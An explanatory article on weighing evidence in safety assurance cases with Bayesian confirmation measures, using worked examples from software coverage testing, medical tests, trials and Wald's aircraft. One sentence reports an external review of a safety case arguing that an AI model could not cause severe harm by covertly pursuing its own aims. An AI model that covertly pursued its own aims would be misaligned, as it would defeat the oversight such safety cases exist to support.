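# Using confirmation measures to weigh evidence in assurance arguments

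## Assurance arguments and the probabilities used to judge their evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property, usually safety or security. Developers write one to satisfy themselves that the system has this property, and regulators or other assessors review it before they allow the system into service. Assurance cases are standard for railways and nuclear power in Europe and for some medical devices in the United States, according to *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (Rushby, 2015).

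Confirmation measures come from the Bayesian philosophy of science, where philosophers use them to grade how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim over its negation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed that engineers weigh the evidence in assurance cases in the same way. In their method, also called Assurance 2.0, reasoning steps should be deductive and evidence should be weighed explicitly.

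Testing alone cannot show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. Commercial aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures down to about one in a billion flight hours. Without other evidence, a system that has run for some number of hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for the same number again without one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that direct testing would therefore take around 115,000 years. Assessors have to rely on indirect evidence about how the system was designed, built and checked, and they need some way to judge what each item is worth.

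### Coverage testing and unreachable code

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a small example of such indirect evidence. Software sometimes contains unreachable code, which should never run, such as debugging routines that the developers have disabled for normal operation. Engineers regard this code as hazardous because experience shows that a fault can make it reachable, with unpredictable consequences. The developers therefore want to claim that their software contains no unreachable code.

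Their evidence is a test campaign in which they derived tests from the requirements, ran them, and recorded how much of the program's structure the tests exercised. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding target common in aviation, requires the tests to show that each condition in a branching decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. If tests drawn only from the requirements reach the whole structure, the program can contain little unreachable code.

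In an assurance case, a claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its environment. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments that bear on a claim. In the example, the evidence is the whole test campaign and its records, rather than any single test. The argument connects the evidence to the claim in steps, and diagrams usually show it as a tree with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

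A reasoning step leads from one or more lower claims, called subclaims, to a parent claim. For example, someone might argue that a test process is sound because its procedure is sound, the means of judging each test outcome is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. Most steps also have a side-claim, which states a condition the step needs in order to hold. Here the side-claim would be that the subclaims cover every threat to the soundness of the process. A side-claim is logically another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby set it apart because much of the doubt about an argument tends to concern such conditions, which a reader could easily overlook.

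Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The first goes from the evidence to a *measured claim*, which states what the evidence is, such as "the tests achieved the specified coverage". The second goes from the measured claim to a *useful claim*, which states what the evidence means for this system, such as "the software contains no unreachable code". To justify the second step, the developers cite a theory, which is a separate technical account of how this kind of testing works and what it can support. The theory comes with a side-claim that the developers measured coverage on the executable object code. The processor runs object code, and a compiler can add branches to it that do not appear in the source. If the team measured coverage on the source code, Bloomfield and Rushby set confidence in the side-claim at zero.

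Separating the measured claim from the useful claim lets assessors tell whether a doubt concerns the records or the inference, which they could not do if the argument went straight from "we tested" to "no unreachable code". Few assessors will dispute the measured claim once they have seen the records, and in the 2025 report its probability given the evidence is 1 unless somebody has reason to estimate it. They may well dispute the inference from coverage to the absence of unreachable code. When Bloomfield and Rushby weigh the evidence, they therefore let C stand for the useful claim and E for the measured claim.

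### Why logic judges one part and probability the other

Rushby wanted reasoning steps to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the parent claim must be true. Many assurance cases accept subclaims that strongly suggest their parent without guaranteeing it. Rushby rejected this for two reasons. The first is that assurance cases are too large for anyone to hold in mind, so reviewers have to check them one step at a time. A step that only suggests its conclusion leaves a gap. Either the gap is negligible, in which case the author could have called the step deductive, or another part of the case deals with it, in which case the reviewer cannot judge the step by itself.

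His second reason is that nobody can say how big the gap is. Some missing premise would turn the suggestive step into a deductive one (if no premise could, the step is a fallacy). An author who knew anything about that premise should have written it down, so Rushby infers from its absence that the author knows nothing about it and can't estimate how much doubt it brings. This inference is a little too quick, since an engineer may know exactly what is missing and roughly how often it holds. But Rushby can answer that the engineer should then state the premise as a claim and find evidence for it. The rule thus moves doubt down the argument tree to the steps where evidence supports claims.

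The results of a test campaign cannot logically prove the claim "no unreachable code". A program with unreachable code could still produce a good coverage report, for instance if someone had set up the measuring tool wrongly. The results therefore support belief in the claim only to a degree, and probability is the standard way to express degrees of belief. Assessors weigh the evidence, and once its weight passes some threshold, they accept the useful claim as a premise and reason from it by logic. The standard for the finished case is *indefeasibility*, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

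The division is less strict in practice than in Rushby's original proposal. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities to weigh the step from measured to useful claim, even though they call it a substitution, and substitutions elsewhere in a case are reasoning steps, which are judged by logic. Rushby also conceded that strictly deductive steps may be very hard to construct, but he replied that assurance is hard and that any ease gained from looser reasoning would be illusory. By 2025, he and Bloomfield still preferred deductive steps but allowed an assessor to attach a discount to the inference where a deductive step is not feasible.

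### From prior odds to posterior odds

These probabilities are subjective, meaning that each is a person's judgement of how likely something is, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The judgement need not come from counting anything, and two competent assessors may give different figures. Each assessor's figures must still obey the laws of probability, so an assessor who gives the claim C a probability of 0.8 must give its negation, the counterclaim not-C, a probability of 0.2.

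The *prior*, P(C), is the probability an assessor gives the claim before taking the evidence into account. The *posterior*, P(C|E), is the probability afterwards, where the bar reads "given". The *likelihood*, P(E|C), is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, such as the probability of this coverage result if the software has no unreachable code. The counterclaim has its own likelihood, P(E|not-C). The two likelihoods need not add up to 1. Both could be close to 1, in which case the evidence would be little help in distinguishing the claim from the counterclaim.

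Rushby holds that even experts find posteriors hard to judge directly, and that likelihoods seem easier because predicting what one would observe in a given state of the world is simpler than inferring the state from an observation. For example, an engineer can imagine a program with a stray debugging routine and ask what the coverage report would look like.

*Odds* are another way of writing a probability: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. With odds, the rule for taking in new evidence becomes very short. It starts from the fact that the probability of C and E both being true has two equivalent forms:

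P(C|E) × P(E) = P(E|C) × P(C)

The same holds for the counterclaim:

P(not-C|E) × P(E) = P(E|not-C) × P(not-C)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence:

P(C|E) / P(not-C|E) = (P(C) / P(not-C)) × (P(E|C) / P(E|not-C))

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, P(E|C) divided by P(E|not-C). The evidence changes the odds only through that ratio.

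To illustrate with invented figures for the coverage example, suppose an assessor knows the development team and starts with a probability of 0.8 that the software has no unreachable code, which makes the prior odds 4. If the claim is true, the assessor thinks the tests would reach the specified coverage with probability 0.9, since they might fall short if the team had left some tests out. If the claim is false, coverage should fall short, but the tool may misreport or someone may have approved a branch that no test exercised, so the assessor gives the same result a probability of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The posterior odds are 4 × 9 = 36, and the posterior probability is 36/37, or about 0.97.

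Counting programs gives the same answer. Of 1,000 programs like this one, 800 would have no unreachable code, and 720 of those would reach the coverage target. The other 200 would have unreachable code, and 20 of those would reach the target. Among the programs that reach it, those without unreachable code outnumber those with it by 720 to 20, or 36 to 1.

### Adding instead of multiplying

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so taking logarithms of both sides turns the rule into an addition:

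log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The statistician I. J. Good used the last term as his measure of the *weight of evidence*. It is positive when the evidence favours the claim, zero when the evidence is equally probable under the claim and the counterclaim, and negative when the evidence favours the counterclaim. These signs make it a confirmation measure, one of many that philosophers have built from the same few probabilities.

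Subtracting the log prior odds from both sides shows that the weight of evidence is also the logarithm of the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) derives this line by line. In the coverage example, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 and the ratio of posterior to prior odds is 36/4, so both formulas give the logarithm of 9.

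Alan Turing, who also worked at Bletchley Park, used logarithms for a practical reason. A cryptographic calculation could involve thousands of factors, and adding small scores was far quicker than multiplying the factors. In his wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, now available in a modern typeset edition (Turing, 2015), he called the odds rule the "factor principle" and measured evidence in decibans, named after the town of Banbury. Evidence worth one deciban multiplies the odds by the tenth root of ten, about 1.26, so the score is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. On this scale the assessor of the coverage tests starts at 6.02 decibans, gains 9.54 from the evidence and finishes at 15.56.

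Turing's own illustration concerns a man who may have died of heart failure. He supposes that one man in five does, which makes the prior odds 1/4, and cheerfully admits that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". Three things are known about the dead man:

| Fact | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in his bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 8/3 | 4.3 |
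| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 12/5 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |

The scores add up to 18.1 decibans. The prior odds of 1/4 add about −6, which leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 that the man died of heart failure. Adding the scores is valid only because Turing assumes that the facts are independent of one another both among men who died of heart failure and among men who died of something else.

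### How the proposal developed

Turing probably wrote his paper in 1941 or early 1942, since it gives Hitler's age as 52. His problems suited the method unusually well. For one standard cipher, he knew the possible keys in advance and could take his likelihoods from a count of 1,000 letters of English text. His guesses were mostly about the priors. For example, he put the chance of one suspected rule in a cipher at 1 in 5,000,000 and called the reasoning behind the figure "rather insecure". Software assessors seldom have comparable data. For the coverage tests, the likelihoods are as much a matter of judgement as the prior.

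Good brought the idea into peacetime statistics with his 1950 book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, and philosophers of science later developed it into confirmation theory. At a workshop in Japan in November 2015, Rushby proposed applying it to assurance cases. The parts of his proposal were old, but he had not seen anyone describe the combination before, with probability at the leaves of the argument and deductive logic everywhere above them. He did not think assessors had to attach numbers to the probabilities, but he thought understanding how the measures work would improve their judgement.

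The 2020 manifesto made this weighing part of a complete method and gave more prominence to the counterclaim, partly to guard against confirmation bias, since people who write an assurance case generally want it to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby were as reserved about numbers as Rushby had been. They advised against numerical values in most cases and thought rough grades such as "low", "medium" and "high" would already help a lot. Their 2022 report, revised in May 2024, is the fullest treatment of the measures and describes prototype software for calculating them. The 2024 paper, revised in August 2025, is a shorter account of the same approach.

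The December 2025 report also addresses how to calculate confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts, so it uses numbers much more freely. In the revised version that Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) issued in March, logical soundness and the search for objections remain the primary tests of a case, and the numbers are an additional tool. A month later, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) described how six outside reviewers applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The two who weighed the evidence with confirmation theory valued the exercise because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but they found its outputs "not directly useful".

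## Separating support for a claim from the probability that it is true

The assessor in the coverage example gave the claim that the software has no unreachable code a probability of 0.8 before seeing the tests and 0.97 afterward. Bloomfield and Rushby warn in their 2022 report that confidence in a claim is different from confidence that the evidence justifies it. P(C|E) may be high mainly because P(C) was already high.

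Three invented cases show how far apart the two can be:

| Prior | Posterior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 49 | 99 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1/99 | 1 | 99 |

Evidence that raises the probability of a claim from 0.98 to 0.99 is only about twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. It halves the remaining doubt, so it may still be worth obtaining for a critical system. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.99 takes far stronger evidence, for which the same ratio is 99. An assessor who looked only at the posterior probabilities would see 0.99 in both cases. Evidence with a ratio of 99 raises a probability of 0.01 only to 0.5, which leaves the claim as likely to be false as true.

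### A positive test for a rare disease

Bloomfield and Rushby work through a standard example from psychology. One person in a hundred has a disease. A test always detects it, so P(E|C) is 1, but the test is also positive for 10% of people without the disease, so P(E|not-C) is 0.1. When someone tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 and the prior odds are 1/99, so the posterior odds are 10/99. That is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%.

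Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and all of them test positive. Of the other 990, 99 also test positive, so only 10 of the 109 people with a positive result (about 9%) are ill. Subjects in experiments put the probability of illness after a positive result at 85% on average, perhaps because they judge how strongly the result supports illness rather than how probable illness is.

The positive test result is good evidence of disease because it raises the probability of disease from 1% to 9%. It lowers the probability that the person is free of the disease from 99% to 91%, so it is evidence against that claim. An assessor who accepted every claim with a probability above 90% would still conclude that the person is free of the disease, even though the test result counts against it.

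### Carnap's two senses of confirmation

Philosophers have used the word "confirmation" for both the support evidence gives a claim and the probability that the claim is true. Rudolf Carnap separated the two in 1962, in the second edition of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Confirmation as *firmness* is how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. Confirmation as *increase in firmness* is how much new evidence raises that probability. Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, notes that Carnap devoted almost the whole book to firmness and tended to slide between the two senses in his early work. The posterior probability measures firmness, while the confirmation measures proposed for assurance cases all measure the increase in firmness.

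An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the difference matters. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as confirming that the father is guilty, but would have taken the lack of a report as confirming it too, on the theory that violence had prompted the denial. This is inconsistent if confirmation means an increase in firmness. The prior is an average of the probabilities one would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, so those probabilities cannot both be higher than the prior. The inconsistency disappears if confirmation means firmness, because someone already convinced of the father's guilt may still think it probable whatever the child says.

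The same thing can happen with coverage tests. Suppose an assessor starts at 0.98 and uses the earlier likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1. If the tests reach the coverage target, the posterior is 0.998. If they fall short, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9 and the posterior is 0.84. If "confirmed" meant "more likely true than false", both results would confirm the claim, even though the second lowered its probability. Good rejected that usage in 1968, writing that one ought not to say evidence confirmed a hypothesis if it left the hypothesis close to certain but less probable than before.

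### The argument for judging evidence by support

Rushby objects that the significance of a posterior depends on the prior behind it, which may reflect ignorance or, in law, prejudice. In an assurance case, optimism is the more likely problem, since developers who have spent years on a system usually believe it is safe. Suppose the rule is to accept a claim once its posterior passes 0.95. An assessor with a prior of 0.98 would accept the claim with no evidence, and would also accept it after a test campaign that sound and unsound programs pass equally often, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 0.98. The finished case would then contain a test report and a probability above the threshold, and a later reader would naturally assume that the probability came from the tests.

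A reader who has the likelihood ratio as well as the posterior can see how strongly the evidence supports the claim, separately from what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose two assessors both give the coverage result a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. They agree on a likelihood ratio of 9, even if one starts with a prior of 0.5 and the other with 0.98. Their posteriors, 0.9 and 0.998, differ only because their priors do. A posterior can be very high even when the evidence is weak. In Rushby's model of software testing, it reached 99.49% although an incorrect system had a 33% chance of passing the tests.

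This separation only partly protects against optimism. Likelihoods are judgements too, and an optimist may underestimate the chance that a program with unreachable code would pass the tests. But that estimate depends on how the tests work, so a reviewer can dispute it by examining the measuring tool or the procedure. The reviewer has much less to examine when a prior of 0.98 rests on general goodwill towards the developers.

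### The comparison with criminal trials

Rushby compares the assessor with a criminal jury. Criminal law has traditionally been reluctant to convict the innocent, even if that means acquitting some of the guilty. Rushby takes from Gardner-Medwin the idea that juries should therefore ask how the evidence could have arisen. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Gardner-Medwin (2011) argues that a jury can rationally acquit a defendant it thinks is very probably guilty, because there is a reasonable likelihood that such evidence could have arisen against an innocent person.

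Gardner-Medwin gives the example of a mother whose infants have died in circumstances that fit either murder or sudden infant death syndrome, a rare condition that leaves no specific signs. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year in some country nine mothers each murder two of their infants and one mother loses two to natural causes, and that nothing distinguishes the cases. Each mother is then guilty with probability 0.9. A court that convicted on this evidence would imprison one innocent mother a year, which Gardner-Medwin thinks a jury might reasonably find unacceptable. If only one mother a year committed murder, the probability of guilt would drop to 0.5, although nothing about the particular defendant had changed. He considers it improper for a conviction to depend on how many other people have committed the crime.

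The Royal Statistical Society had taken a different view in 2002, when it wrote to the Lord Chancellor about the case of Sally Clark. The Society pointed out that two murders in a family may be even rarer than two natural deaths, so a court has to compare the explanations rather than consider only how rare one of them is. Gardner-Medwin agrees that this is a rational way to work out the probability of guilt. He denies that a high probability is enough to convict, partly because jurors' priors may depend on things like how the defendant is dressed. But he concedes that it would be unreasonable to convict anyone without somehow concluding that guilt was highly probable.

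Rushby says that confirmation measures have the property Gardner-Medwin wants, but they match it only loosely. Gardner-Medwin's test concerns only how easily innocent people could come to face such evidence, which corresponds to P(E|not-C). A likelihood ratio also depends on P(E|C), and this makes a large difference in the example of the infants. Two deaths are certain if the mother murdered two infants and extremely rare in any one innocent family, so the ratio is enormous and favours conviction whether the country has nine such murderers a year or one. Gardner-Medwin instead reaches his acquittal by counting how often the deaths would occur among innocent families across the whole country.

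His way of counting is useful in assurance, where developers also choose which evidence to present. Suppose a faulty system passes a certain kind of check 10% of the time and a sound system always passes. Passing one such check then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the developers run three independent checks and report only one that the system passed, a faulty system has a 27% chance of passing at least one, and the ratio falls to about 3.7. An assessor who does not know about the other two checks will overrate the evidence.

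### The argument for judging claims by the posterior

Whoever decides whether to deploy a system needs to know how probable it is that the system is safe. A likelihood ratio alone does not give this probability. If an assessor assigns a prior of 0.01 to the claim that a large program contains no faults, a test campaign with a ratio of 10 would raise the probability only to 9%, as in the disease test. Even a ratio of 99 would raise it only to 50%.

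DNA evidence is a more extreme case. Suppose a random person's DNA has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a sample from a crime scene, and the culprit's DNA always matches. A match then has a likelihood ratio of a million. If the police test a suspect who is already 50% likely to be guilty based on other evidence, a match has about a one-in-a-million chance of being false. Now suppose the police have no suspect and find a single match by searching a database, and 100,000 other people who could have committed the crime are not in the database. By Gardner-Medwin's formula, the chance that this match is false is about 1 in 11. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, but the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1 for the suspect and 1 to 100,000 for the person from the database.

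Certifying aircraft also requires priors. The estimate that direct testing would take 115,000 years assumes that assessors know nothing else about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assessors who are already 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults. Under conservative Bayesian inference, if the system then completes some number of test hours without a failure, it is likely to run for ten times as many hours without a critical failure. Assessors also need assurance at first only for the early months and the first few aircraft, and they can extend it as operating experience accumulates. With both changes, around 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate.

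Bloomfield and Rushby insist that this prior confidence must itself be justified, for example by evidence that the developers verified the software against its specification. The prior is, in effect, the posterior from earlier evidence. Rushby's worry about prejudice therefore applies to some priors much more than to others. An assessor can reject a prior based only on hope and still accept one based on a documented record. Since both may appear in the assurance case as 0.95, the author of the case should state where the figure came from.

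### Which errors each criterion risks

In 2015 Rushby called the choice of acceptance criterion "a topic for debate". He expected a criterion based on a confirmation measure to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim, but also to rule out some good ones. He thought a criterion that assesses the claim more directly would maximise utility but might admit some false claims.

This holds for claims that are probable to begin with. For improbable claims, the errors can be in the opposite direction, as two invented batches of 1,000 claims show. Every true claim in both batches yields the evidence, and the second batch has the same proportions as the disease test.

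| | Mostly true claims | Mostly false claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 980 | 10 |
| False claims | 20 | 990 |
| Chance that a false claim yields the evidence | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 10 |
| True claims with the evidence | 980 | 10 |
| False claims with the evidence | 10 | 99 |
| Posterior | 0.99 | 0.09 |

Suppose one assessor accepts any claim with a posterior above 0.95, and a second requires a likelihood ratio of at least 10. Among the mostly true claims, the first assessor accepts 990. Only 10 of these are false, but they are half of all the false claims in the batch. The second assessor accepts none of the claims and so rejects 980 true ones. Among the mostly false claims, the first assessor accepts none and so rejects 10 true ones, while the second accepts 109, of which 99 are false.

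Requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 10 guarantees that at most a tenth of false claims will be accepted, if the likelihoods are right. Requiring a high posterior limits the proportion of accepted claims that are false, if the priors are right as well. Rushby preferred to leave the final decision to human judgement, informed by several quantities. In practice, *Assurance 2.0* also needs more than one of these quantities. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), assessors weigh an item of evidence by the change from prior to posterior, and the method then uses the posterior to carry probabilities through the rest of the argument.

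Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers and assessors to state whether they are judging probability or confirmation. To judge how much a test campaign should change belief in a claim, an assessor needs the likelihood ratio, which depends on P(E|not-C), the probability that a system without the property would produce the same result. The probability that the claim is true after the tests is the posterior, and calculating it also requires a prior that somebody is prepared to defend.

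## Stating the claim, its rivals and what the evidence shows

To judge P(E|not-C) for the coverage tests, an assessor has to imagine a program that contains unreachable code and still produces a good coverage report. This is much easier with a specific example, such as a program where the compiler added a branch that nobody measured. So before anyone asks for a probability, the developers should write down the measured claim, the useful claim and the theory that links them, then list the specific ways the useful claim could be false while the evidence looked the same.

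### Writing the claims and naming the theory

The measured claim should contain only what the developers observed and how they observed it. "The software is well tested" is too vague, because two readers could agree with it and picture different evidence. A better claim for the coverage example would be "The team derived tests from the requirements alone and ran them on the object code of the release build, and the tool reported full MC/DC coverage."

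A faulty tool may report full coverage when the tests did not reach it. With the wording "the tool reported full coverage", the assessor allows for a faulty tool when estimating P(E|not-C). If the claim is instead that the tests reached full coverage, a faulty tool is a reason to doubt that measured claim, and the assessor accounts for the doubt in the step from the records to the claim. Either wording works as long as the assessor counts the doubt once. An assessor might count it in both steps, or leave it out of both by assuming the other step covers it.

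Bloomfield and Rushby recommend packaging test results with their provenance. The provenance includes the test oracle (the means of judging whether each outcome is correct), the method of generating tests and measuring coverage, the platform, and the versions of the requirements and software. The team can review the package as a whole and seal it with a cryptographic checksum, so that nobody later combines results from one build with the records of another. The package is also a good place to look for rivals to the claim, since any item in it could be wrong.

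The useful claim should be the one the rest of the argument needs. "The software contains no unreachable code" is different from "the software contains no unintended functions", because an operator might reach an unintended function through an undocumented command. If the argument relies on the claim about unintended functions, the developers should state that claim and assess how the evidence bears on it.

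The theory that links the two claims should cover what can go wrong with this kind of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the role of a theory with an example from a tutorial by Holloway. A teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents and has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. The father can check these four things, but he may not know whether they are the right things to check. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave that to a separate theory of how young men drive, written by specialists. The father would then only have to show that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

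### Listing the rivals

A useful rival describes a situation in which the claim is false and explains why the evidence would look the same anyway. "The coverage tool is faulty" is not enough, since a program measured with a faulty tool may still have no unreachable code. "The program contains a leftover debugging routine, and the tool wrongly marked it as exercised" is a rival. A list for the coverage example might begin like this:

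| What the program contains | Why the report still shows full coverage | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| An unreachable branch added by the compiler | The team measured coverage on the source code | Measuring coverage on the object code |
| A leftover debugging routine | The tool marked the routine as exercised when no test had run it | Trying the tool on a program with a known unreachable branch |
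| A debugging routine that the developers had disabled | A tester noticed the gap in coverage and wrote a test that switched the routine on | Tracing every test back to a requirement |
| A routine that should never run | A fault sent the program into the routine during a test, and a faulty oracle passed the result | Checking the oracle against outcomes worked out by hand |
| A routine present only in the delivered build | The team tested a different build | Comparing the checksums of the two builds |

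The faulty oracle is easy to overlook here because coverage is measured without the oracle. It more obviously threatens the claim that the software behaves correctly. The rival to that claim is that the software gives wrong answers and the oracle accepts them, perhaps because one engineer misread a requirement and wrote both the code and the expected results.

Several of these checks are quick. Comparing two checksums takes minutes, and if they match, the team can rule out that rival before asking anyone for a probability. Only the remaining rivals need a share of the counterclaim's probability.

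Bloomfield and Rushby instead suggest looking first for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, and considering counterclaims at the end. But how surprising a result would be depends on why the claim is false. For example, full coverage would be very surprising if the program contained a stray debugging routine and the testing was otherwise sound, but not if a tester had switched the routine on to close the gap. Developers who list the rivals first can choose evidence that distinguishes the claim from each of them.

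### Wald and the aircraft that did not return

A measured claim can be wrong because it leaves out how the data came to be collected. Bloomfield and Rushby take their example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour to its planes. Examiners had counted the bullet holes in damaged planes that came back:

| Part of the plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
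|---|---|
| Everything not listed below | 1.80 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Engine | 1.11 |

Of the three named components, the fuselage had the most holes for its size. The examiners saw only planes that had survived, so Bloomfield and Rushby correct the measured claim from "the fuselage is the part with the heaviest damage" to "the fuselage is the part of the plane that can survive heaviest damage". The first wording suggests that the fuselage needs the armour, but the corrected claim points to the engines, because planes with heavy engine damage had probably crashed. The advice to armour the engines is usually credited to the mathematician Abraham Wald.

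The figures alone do not establish that engine hits were more dangerous, because enemy fire might have struck the engines less often. W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the group, later recalled that Wald had good evidence that hits in combat fell evenly over the plane. If they did, and if each hit's chance of bringing a plane down did not depend on the other hits, the chance of surviving an engine hit was about 64% (1.11/1.73) of the chance of surviving a fuselage hit. The conclusion about armour therefore also needs evidence about where bullets land.

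Wald also worked out how to estimate what had happened to the missing planes. In one example from his wartime memoranda, reprinted in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), 400 planes fly a mission and 380 return. Of the planes that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Wald assumed that only enemy hits bring planes down and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability, q.

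He then imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets. A plane that would have taken two dummy hits returns from real combat with probability q², so the 20 planes that came back with two hits must represent 20/q² planes in all. The same reasoning applies to the other groups. Since 320 of the 400 planes came back without a hit, the planes that were hit must total 80:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

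The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. On these assumptions, about 12 of the 20 lost planes went down on their first hit.

The story about the armour is less certain than the mathematics. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for its best-known parts. Wald did not recommend in his memoranda where to put armour, and the group generally answered only the questions it received. Casselman softened this judgement in a postscript after learning that Wallis had described the military as inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Bloomfield and Rushby's point about the measured claim holds whether or not the story is true. A software team would make the same mistake if it omitted from its log every test that crashed the test equipment. The claim "every recorded test passed" would then be true but would reveal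 little about how the software behaves.

### The ace of hearts and claims with several parts

Evidence can strongly support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and reports only that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4. The likelihood ratio is 17, because the report is certain if the card is the ace of hearts and has a probability of 3/51 if it is not. If the card is the ace of hearts, it must be red, but the report leaves the probability that it is red at 1/2, since two of the four aces are red.

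| Claim | Before | After "it is an ace" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card is the ace of hearts | 1/52 | 1/4 | 17 |
| The card is a heart | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| The card is red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A claim that follows from another must be at least as probable, and here 1/2 is more than 1/4. But evidence that supports the original claim may give no support to the one that follows from it. "The card is the ace of hearts" combines two claims, that the card is an ace and that it is a heart, and the report supports only the first.

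Bloomfield and Rushby require that when a useful claim is a conjunction (several parts joined by "and"), each part has its own indefeasible support. They would not accept "the card is the ace of hearts" based on the report, whatever its likelihood ratio.

The parts of a claim may be harder to see in an assurance case. Suppose the developers write "the software contains no unreachable code and always responds within its deadline". An assessor gives the two parts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and treats them as independent, so the whole claim starts at 0.40. If the coverage tests raise the probability of no unreachable code to 0.97, as in the earlier example, the whole claim rises to about 0.49. The tests support the whole claim, but the probability that the software meets its deadline is still 0.5. Anyone who later used the claim to show that the software was fast enough would have no evidence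 for that. The simplest remedy is to write two useful claims and weigh the evidence for each.

### Ravens, and evidence that fits the claim

The philosopher Carl Hempel found a paradox in the seemingly obvious idea that an instance of a general claim supports it. If the idea is right, each black raven is some evidence that all ravens are black. But "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", and a white shoe is an instance of the second statement. A white shoe should therefore also be evidence that all ravens are black.

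Bloomfield and Rushby answer with Nicod's criterion, after the philosopher Jean Nicod. As they use it, only observations of ravens should affect our judgement of whether all ravens are black. For developers, this means choosing evidence about the system itself. Tests of the release that will enter service bear directly on its safety, while tests of an earlier product need a further argument that the two are alike. Some philosophers, including Karmon (2026) in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, instead use Nicod's name for the principle that instances confirm a generalisation, which is one of the premises of the paradox.

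Observations of the right kind of object can still count against the claim they seem to support. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, showed this with crows in place of ravens. An observer knows that she lives in one of two worlds:

| | All crows are black | One crow is white |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
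| Chance that a random bird is a black crow | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

She picks a bird at random from all the birds in her world, and it is a black crow. That result is about ten times as probable in the world with the white crow as in the world where all crows are black, so it is evidence against the claim that all crows are black. If she initially gave the claim a probability of 0.5, that probability falls to about 0.09.

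Good also explained why a black crow seems to be favourable evidence. The weight of the observation is the sum of the weight from learning that the bird is a crow and the weight from then learning that it is black. The corresponding likelihood ratios multiply. The first divides the odds on the claim by about ten, because crows are much more common in the other world, and the second multiplies them by only 1.001. If the observer had deliberately picked a crow and then checked its colour, only the 1.001 would apply and the bird would slightly favour the claim. Measuring the evidence from "We saw a black crow" therefore requires knowing how the observer chose the bird.

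Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Good had not refuted the principle about instances. Hempel meant it to apply to a black crow considered without any other information, whereas Good's observer knows the populations of both worlds. This may save the principle as a piece of logic, but it is little help to an assessor, who always knows something about the system and how the developers tested it.

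A similar situation could arise with software faults. Suppose the developers claim that they have repaired every fault in a program, and a reviewer picks a module at random and finds a repaired fault. This is an instance of the claim. But if carefully written programs have few faults, all of which get repaired, while carelessly written ones have many, one or two of which remain, the repaired fault is evidence that the program was written carelessly. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby advise collecting evidence that rules out the alternative explanation. In Good's example, looking at more birds would soon reveal how common crows are. The reviewer could likewise sample more modules.

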